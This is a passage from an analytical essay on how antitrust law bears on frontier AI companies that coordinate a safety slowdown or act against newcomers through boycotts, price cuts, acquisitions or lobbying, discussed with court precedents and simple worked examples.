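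But those distributors had accepted definite terms and then carried them out. The September exchange set no speed, date or limit on capability. Musk wrote "Dario is right", which would be hard to enforce as a promise. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, but that step was to admit outside evaluators, which doesn't reduce output. The companies' best defence is therefore that their endorsements were too vague to commit them to slowing down.

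The plaintiffs' evidence isn't limited to the posts. Altman said two days later that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs also allege a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand internal documents, the group's discussions will matter more than anything on social media. Lehane didn't name SpaceXAI, so the evidence against it looks weakest.

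Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. According to Stan, the plaintiffs use the first statement as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and the second as evidence that they went ahead anyway. This could discourage other executives from asking for permission publicly.

**Proving harm.** Subscription prices didn't rise, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", in which customers pay the same price for a service that improves more slowly than it would have under competition. Suppose 20 million subscribers each get a service worth $1 a month less than it should be. After a year, they have lost $240 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $720 million.

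To win damages, the plaintiffs have to show how fast the models would have improved without an agreement. They concede that the effect on products had not appeared by September, since development takes months. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model is more concrete evidence, but Anthropic announced it as its own choice. An injunction may be more realistic than damages, because it requires them to show only a threatened loss.

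By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, but none had responded, Levine reports. Their responses were due on 14 and 15 October, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins has scheduled the first case conference for 23 December. The court has not certified a class or ruled on any of the arguments. Subscribers' antitrust claims can fail. A California federal judge threw out ChatGPT users' antitrust claim in a different dispute, over OpenAI's use of Microsoft's cloud computing, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

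### The fight over an exemption

The companies' request for protection has been poorly received in Washington. Three days after Amodei's essay, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He called the regulations they wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

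The administration later called the exemption bid "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors away from a profitable company, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption that the companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Much of the disagreement is about how broad the exemption should be.

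Congress has been divided over exempting AI companies from antitrust law. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But when the subscribers sued in September, they could still say that Congress had enacted no such exemption. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

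Most of the antitrust experts on a politically diverse panel consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, also opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One, quoted in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), pointed to a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought *Professional Engineers* might forbid agencies to balance safety against competition at all. If so, guidance could clarify the law on joint safety tests but could not make a slowdown legal.

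Ferguson's position may be close to the panel's. In December 2024 he voted against withdrawing the government's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so he could be suspicious of an exemption and still favour new guidance.

### Lawful ways to slow down

The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The next table compares six routes. The times are rough estimates based on past practice.

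| Route | What it covers | Time needed | If a newcomer joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing alone | A developer's own decisions | None | The newcomer decides for itself |
| Business review letter | One described plan | Usually months | May need a new letter |
| Research-venture registration | Joint research and testing | A filing within 90 days of the agreement | Another filing within 90 days |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Actions that the government has approved | About three months in 2020 | The newcomer can sign |
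| New collaboration guidelines | General types of cooperation | Six months to two years | No new filing, but the analysis may change |
| Statute | Whatever Congress decides | Possibly years | Can apply automatically |

A developer may slow down alone without anyone's permission, and it may watch its rivals and adjust to what they do. But it has to be careful about announcing the conditions on which it would slow down. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on what conditions the company would stop undercutting its only large rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude and reached a settlement with Valassis in 2006, although it didn't claim that the rival had accepted. Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did has a similar structure. Its defence would be that a safety policy has readers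 other than Anthropic's competitors.

In a business review letter, the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. During the pandemic it promised answers within seven days, so it can work quickly if it chooses. But the letter doesn't bind the courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four in *Buist*, and the department can change its mind. It also reviews only proposed conduct, so a letter wouldn't cover any meetings the companies have already held since July.

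**Research ventures.** Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies that register a joint research venture get the rule of reason instead of the per se rule, and pay only actual damages if they lose. The act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, and members can join or leave as long as they report the change. This would suit developers who wanted to test each other's unreleased models. But a slowdown would fall outside the act, which excludes agreements to restrict output, as Felstead points out, and most limits on the members' other research.

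The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, a term that includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. Officials attend the meetings, and the attorney general has to find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. The government's 2020 agreement on pandemic supplies took effect about three months after the first public meeting and was to last five years.

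Of the existing routes, this one fits pacing best, because it can admit newcomers and includes someone who isn't a competitor in the discussions. Using it for pacing would still be a stretch, since past agreements have mostly helped the government get more of something, such as tankers or medical supplies, and none has been used to get less. It would not protect participants from European law. It also depends on the president, and the current one has called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy".

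The guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 contained "safety zones" for cooperation they were unlikely to challenge. One covered joint research if at least three other independent groups were capable of similar work. The agencies have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions ask for protection for AI safety work. If new guidelines kept a test like this, the spread of know-how would make it easier to pass. When more outsiders can do similar work, an agreement among the leaders harms competition less, though it also slows the frontier less. The old zones never covered per se violations, so they would not have protected a joint limit on capabilities.

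**A statute.** Competitors may jointly lobby for a law, even one that would restrict them all, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. If Congress ordered every developer to stop at a certain capability threshold, compliance would not be a conspiracy, and the antitrust problem would mostly disappear. Like the law Amodei proposed, such an order would also bind newcomers. But passing a law can take years. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability, passed in December 2015, four years after House members introduced a similar bill. In that time, an American newcomer could overtake leaders who had slowed down.

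### The case for and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct from legal challenge if the conduct meets stated conditions. Felstead suggests creating one by amending the research-venture act to allow output restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk. It would require a public process, a time limit and regular review, and would apply only when specific triggers occur, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability.

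The best argument for an antitrust exemption is that fear of litigation stops useful cooperation that might turn out to be legal. A general counsel who expects to win after five years of litigation may still advise against taking part. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released, perhaps because working on unreleased ones seemed legally riskier. Fonseca and Normann's price experiments also suggest that a group of about four leading developers has the most to lose if its members can't talk.

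The same experiments support the sceptics, because the effect of talking continued after the talks ended. Executives who meet legally to discuss safety could reach an understanding about prices or customers that lasts without further meetings. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. An exemption that Congress wrote for today's leading companies could also quickly become obsolete, or give them a say in what newcomers must do to enter the market.

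These objections are strong against a general exemption, but weaker against protection for sharing test results and reports of dangerous incidents. Such sharing doesn't slow anyone's products, and an official observer could keep the conversation away from prices. A safe harbour for capability limits is harder to justify. It would let the leading developers limit capabilities but not require them to, so each could still leave the agreement when a newcomer got close, and the newcomer wouldn't be bound by it. If Congress is persuaded that the danger justifies suspending competition over capabilities, it has a good reason to make the limit compulsory.

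## Antitrust law on excluding or buying newcomers

Leaders who can't bind a newcomer to their agreement may try to keep it out of the market or buy it. American antitrust law gives a company considerable freedom to do either alone, but gives competitors very little freedom to do so together. This is awkward for the leaders because a leader that fights or buys a newcomer alone bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit.

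### Refusing to supply a newcomer

A company can usually choose its customers. Anthropic may decide by itself not to sell a newcomer access to Claude, and a cloud company may decide by itself not to rent it computing power, but competitors who agree to refuse a newcomer are running a boycott.

The closest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), which concerned dress designers whose rivals copied their work. The designs had no copyright or patent protection, and the copies usually sold for less. The Guild's 176 dressmakers made more than 60 percent of the women's garments sold wholesale in the United States for $10.75 or more, and they refused to supply shops that stocked copies. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them only because of the Guild's threats. The Guild sent shoppers to inspect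 stores, ran its own tribunals to decide what was a copy, audited its members' books and fined those who broke the rules. According to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*, the boycott cut copying of dresses in the $16.75 range by 75 percent.

The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Guild. It approved the Federal Trade Commission's refusal to hear much of the evidence that the boycott was reasonable and necessary. It said the dressmakers could not have joined together to suppress copying even if copying had been illegal in every state. The Court also objected that the Guild acted as a private government and made members reveal the details of their business. An AI agreement that used inspectors, a tribunal and fines to stop members from supplying outsiders would look very similar to the Guild's.

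In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court said that a boycott is automatically illegal mostly when the boycotters have market power or control something their rivals need. Leaders who jointly withheld their models could argue that a newcomer can build its own, but if that is true, the boycott achieves little. They would have more trouble defending jointly cutting off chips or cloud services, which a newcomer can't easily replace.

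The chipmaker Nvidia could do more to exclude a newcomer than any AI developer could. Jing, who worked on the FTC's investigation of AI partnerships, points out in ProMarket that Nvidia owns stakes in OpenAI and xAI and could favour them while chips are scarce. No public evidence suggests that it has. Since *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a plaintiff who challenges one company's refusal to deal generally has to show that the company gave up profitable business only to harm competition. That would be hard to prove against Nvidia, because it can sell a scarce chip to somebody else at the same price. But if the leading developers asked Nvidia to refuse a newcomer and it agreed, a court could treat the refusal as a conspiracy.

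Leaders can also depend on each other for supplies. Jing describes a $45 billion deal in April under which SpaceX, the owner of xAI, provides computing power to Anthropic. A supplier may learn when its customer plans to train a model, which could help it notice a breach of a non-racing agreement. It could also threaten to reduce service as a punishment, though two competitors who agreed on such a penalty in advance would again have an antitrust problem.

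### Acting together against distillation

Distillation is the AI industry's equivalent of copying dresses. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that people largely see distillation as legitimate unless the copier wants to compete commercially with the original developer. A leading developer can forbid such copying in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who do it.

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Ten days later, a reporter asked Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the partnership. He declined to discuss it but said the department monitors the AI industry. He was open to "creative solutions" but promised to crack down on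 unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

This answer neither approved nor threatened the partnership, so the companies' lawyers had little to rely on. In June the Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance, especially on distillation, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes him as saying that members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

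The companies have a better case than the dressmakers if they only exchange warnings about fraudulent accounts. In 1925 the Supreme Court allowed cement makers to share information about contractors who used special contracts to get more cement than they were entitled to, with each maker still deciding for itself what to do. AI developers could share suspicious payment details or network addresses in the same way. An agreement to cut off everyone on a common list would be much closer to what the Guild did, which was to send its members red cards naming uncooperative shops.

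Warnings may not be enough, because a newcomer needs access to only one of several similar models. The leaders might therefore want to release their best models only to trusted customers for a while, which would work only if they all did it. Just Security acknowledges that such coordination could resemble an illegal limit on output.

The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would protect this kind of cooperation. It covers six kinds of security risk and would allow coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a delay and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce one of those risks. The Just Security article supports the bill, and its authors' organisation advised the sponsors.

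The bill's provision on distillation applies to copying by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. It would be much less useful against a French or American newcomer, and a group of leading companies whose real aim was to preserve their profits would get no protection. In September an American official said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

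### Cutting prices together

A leader acting alone can legally undercut a newcomer in most cases. Under *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a plaintiff who complains of predatory pricing has to prove that the defendant's price was below an appropriate measure of cost and that the defendant had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses later through higher prices.

Courts often compare a company's price with the cost of supplying additional units, which usually excludes money already spent on development. Much of the cost of an AI model is in research and training, so a leading AI company could cut its price close to the cost of running the model without breaking the law.

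Diffusion makes the second part of the test harder to meet. Suppose a price war costs the leaders 9 in total, and they earn an extra 3 in every period after the newcomer leaves until another one arrives. If the chance of an arrival is 20 percent per period, they can expect four such periods and a gain of 12. If it is 50 percent, they can expect one such period and a gain of 3, which is too little to recover their losses. A leader facing many potential newcomers therefore has a better legal defence but less reason to start a price war.

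Leaders who agree on a price cut can't rely on the same defence. It is illegal for competitors to agree on prices, even low ones, although a newcomer seeking damages usually still has to show that the prices were predatory. Section 2 of the Sherman Act also makes it a crime to conspire to monopolize a market, even if the conspiracy fails.

The Supreme Court upheld convictions for this offence in *American Tobacco v. United States* (1946). Three large cigarette companies had raised their prices during the Depression, and brands selling for ten cents a pack had captured almost 23 percent of the market. The large companies cut prices sharply in early 1933, and the cheap brands' share fell to about 6 percent within months. The large companies had also bought the cheap tobacco their new competitors needed, without explaining how they used it. AI leaders who jointly bought chips and left them idle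 would similarly invite suspicion that they were trying to keep the chips from newcomers.

A cheap model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro is in roughly the position of a ten-cent cigarette. OpenAI could match its price on its own, but if OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to drive it out of the market, a court would have a precedent for punishing them.

### Buying a newcomer

Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans buying a company if the purchase may substantially lessen competition. If several leaders buy a newcomer together, their agreement also falls under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. In the earlier example with three leaders, a newcomer was worth 4 as an independent business, but removing it was worth 9 to the leaders. A judge would probably conclude that they were paying to get rid of a competitor.

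Tobacco provides a precedent here too. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up the American Tobacco trust, partly because it had spent millions buying rivals' factories and closing them. Leading AI companies that bought a laboratory to close it could argue that it was dangerous, but in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Court refused to save an anticompetitive merger "on some ultimate reckoning of social or economic debits and credits".

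One leader can buy a newcomer more easily. Companies have to report most deals worth more than about $130 million and wait, usually for 30 days, while the government decides whether to investigate. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, officials measure concentration by adding up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. If the total after a merger exceeds 1,800 and the merger adds more than 100, they presume that it harms competition. A merger between companies with shares of $a$ and $b$ percent adds

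$$(a+b)^2-a^2-b^2 = 2ab.$$

A leader with 30 percent of the market adds 120 by buying a newcomer with 2 percent, but only 60 by buying one with 1 percent. Purchases of the cheapest newcomers therefore often fall below the limit. Officials can still object that a small newcomer would have grown into a serious competitor, but they have to prove that it would have.

Waiting for proof before challenging a purchase doesn't necessarily help, because competitors that emerge later can strengthen the buyer's defense. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A federal judge rejected the case in November 2025, partly because TikTok had become a strong competitor by then.

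The Justice Department is examining Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish open-weight models. Officials want to know whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). A buyer of the site could make new open-weight models harder to find.

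### Hiring the staff instead

A company can get much of what it wants from a start-up without buying it, by hiring its founders and researchers and licensing its technology.

| Deal | What the buyer paid or planned to pay | Who moved |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | About $650 million | Two of three founders and most of the staff |
| Google and Character.AI, 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and some of the researchers |
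| Nvidia and Groq, 2025 | $17 billion | The chief executive and another senior executive |
| Nvidia and Poolside, 2026 | $6 billion for a licence and $1 billion for a stake | More than 100 employees |

Britain's competition authority decided in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, because Microsoft had acquired a working team and its know-how. It then allowed the deal, since Inflection's chatbot had few users. The decision gives regulators a useful precedent for reviewing such deals even when the buyer acquires no shares. It also shows the limits of a review based on existing customers, because Inflection's team might have mattered more in later competition than in the 2024 chatbot market.

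The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with Groq, a maker of AI chips, to avoid a merger review (Stanciuc, 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). The price in the table comes from Kitson (2026), *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*. Nvidia says the arrangement supports innovation, and Groq still operates independently, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*.

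*规避反垄断审查？*, 许's summary of a report by *The New York Times*, says the investigation began soon after Nvidia announced the deal. The department could fine Nvidia but probably won't ask it to undo the deal, and it may find no violation. A fine might not deter anyone, because the maximum for failing to report a merger is about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year, roughly 0.1 percent of the price Nvidia paid.

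If a leading AI company buys a newcomer to slow it down, the newcomer's researchers can still leave and start another company. Hiring the researchers solves this problem, but it also speeds up the leading company's own progress unless the company assigns them to something other than capabilities research.

Section 7 also covers the purchase of part of a company. In 1957 the Supreme Court found that DuPont had violated it by buying a 23 percent stake in General Motors. Jing describes an FTC report that found Microsoft and Amazon had effectively tied their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, to spending on Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

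A leader's small stake in a newcomer does little to restrain the newcomer. If the leader loses 3 when the newcomer enters, but owns a quarter of the newcomer's profit of 4, it gets 1 back. That gives the leader less reason to fight the newcomer, but the newcomer has as much reason to race as before. Giving the newcomer a stake in the leaders would make it care more about their losses, but if it promised not to compete in return, the deal would be an illegal agreement to divide the market.

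### How often buyers kill what they buy

Economists call a purchase a "killer acquisition" if the buyer's purpose is to stop the development of a competing product. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) looked for such purchases in the histories of more than 16,000 drug projects. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's business if it treated the same kind of illness by the same biological mechanism as one of the buyer's drugs.

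Development continued less often after an overlapping purchase. The rate was 13.4 percent for those projects, 17.5 percent for projects whose buyers had no overlapping drug, and 19.9 percent for projects that nobody had bought. Suppose that the overlapping purchases were a mixture of killer acquisitions, with a rate of zero, and ordinary ones, with a rate of 17.5 percent. Since 22.7 percent of all purchases overlapped, the share of killer acquisitions is

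$$\left(1-\frac{13.4}{17.5}\right)\times 22.7\% \approx 5.3\%.$$

Using 19.9 percent for the ordinary purchases raises the estimate to 7.4 percent. Buyers were more likely to stop a project when they faced little competition or when their own patents had many years left. This fits the idea that they were protecting their profits, though they might also have stopped some projects that duplicated their own work. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the value at which companies had to notify the government.

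These percentages don't apply to AI. A drug project has a patent, a defined purpose and a public record of trials, so researchers can see when it stops and the buyer can prevent others from reviving it. An AI team can take its ideas elsewhere, and a buyer can stop work on one model while using the same methods in another. A leading AI company may also buy a newcomer to go faster. But the study does show that some companies buy innovations to stop their development, and that fixed reporting thresholds help them do so unnoticed.

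### Stopping work to help a rival

A leader might also reduce the number of competitors by leaving the race, as OpenAI promised to do if a careful rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield 2021, *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*) examines that promise under European law, which allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

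OpenAI would not violate the European ban on anticompetitive agreements if it decided on its own to slow down or move its researchers to safety work. But it could violate the ban by persuading other developers to make the same promise, because an agreement can be illegal even if nobody carries it out. Hua and Belfield therefore advise each company to decide independently and not to discuss the timing or method with the rival it intends to help.

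Direct help would need its own justification. European rules automatically exempt some joint research, but generally not if the partners are competitors with more than 25 percent of an existing market, or if they limit output. The European Commission replaced these rules in 2023 but kept the 25 percent limit. Two leading developers could easily exceed it. They would then have to prove that their cooperation made AI safer, that customers got a fair share of the benefit, and that a milder measure such as auditing would not have worked. Competition authorities normally expect a race to produce better products, so the companies would need evidence that this one makes products more dangerous.

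The cooperating companies would also have to leave some real competition in place. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22 because cooperation is more likely to be legal if many strong competitors remain outside it, but it would then do less to slow the race. As AI know-how spreads and creates more competitors, OpenAI's promise could become easier to defend in court but less useful. To reduce the legal risk, Hua and Belfield suggest cooperating early, combining skills that neither company has alone, and moving the assisting company's staff into safety research instead of closing its laboratory.

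### Asking the government to burden newcomers

Competitors can jointly ask for a law that would hurt newcomers, even if an agreement among themselves to do the same harm would be illegal. The main precedent is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads had paid for a publicity campaign to turn the public and lawmakers against truckers, who were taking their freight business. They had disguised some of the campaign as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply to the campaign, because people must be free to tell the government what they want, even for selfish reasons.

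Even the subscribers suing four AI companies over the alleged slowdown accept this distinction, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The protection doesn't cover sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits filed only to harass a competitor. It also may not cover lobbying of a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited about 230 people to join a private standards association and vote against plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although many governments routinely adopted the association's code. AI leaders would also risk losing the protection if they wrote a safety standard through an industry group and recruited people to vote for excluding open-weight models.

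Even with legal protection, companies can still be accused of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit themselves instead of the public. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller makes this charge against Amodei. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules. He compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

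The reply is that the rules mostly apply to developers large enough to be dangerous. Amodei's proposed law covers those at or near the frontier, and California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither would normally apply to Miller's start-up. The required waiting period would also delay Anthropic's own models, whereas a company seeking only to exclude competitors would prefer rules that placed no burden on it.

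This reply is convincing for now, but it will weaken as falling training costs let small companies reach the frontier, or at least any fixed threshold of computing power. Suppose a required test costs $5 million. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half of revenue for one that earns $10 million. Congress could reduce the problem by paying for small developers' tests and by letting an agency that the leaders don't control set the standards. The leaders' support for or opposition to those changes would be better evidence of their motives than their essays are.

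### Newcomers abroad

Governments can exclude a foreign newcomer in ways that would be illegal for companies acting together. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and an American chipmaker can't be guilty of conspiracy for obeying. Companies are allowed to lobby for these controls. Just Security reports that in 2026 the government also imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concern about their capabilities.

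Leaders who organised their own embargo would have much less protection. The Sherman Act generally doesn't cover purely foreign trade, but it applies if an agreement has a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on American customers. Many Americans use Chinese open-weight models, so a joint effort to cripple the developers of those models could have such an effect. Private encouragement from an official would not protect the companies. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected that defence from oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to keep prices up.

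The government can also collect and publish information that competitors are nervous about sharing. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and recommended countermeasures that an American developer can adopt without consulting its rivals.

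*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the US accusations about distillation groundless, described distillation as a common practice, and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese developers. Export controls can also encourage a country to replace what it can no longer buy. Miller argues that the American controls of 2022 led China to invest billions in its own chip industry, which now competes with American companies. Even if the controls delay Chinese developers, they don't affect American newcomers, which can buy the same chips as the leaders.
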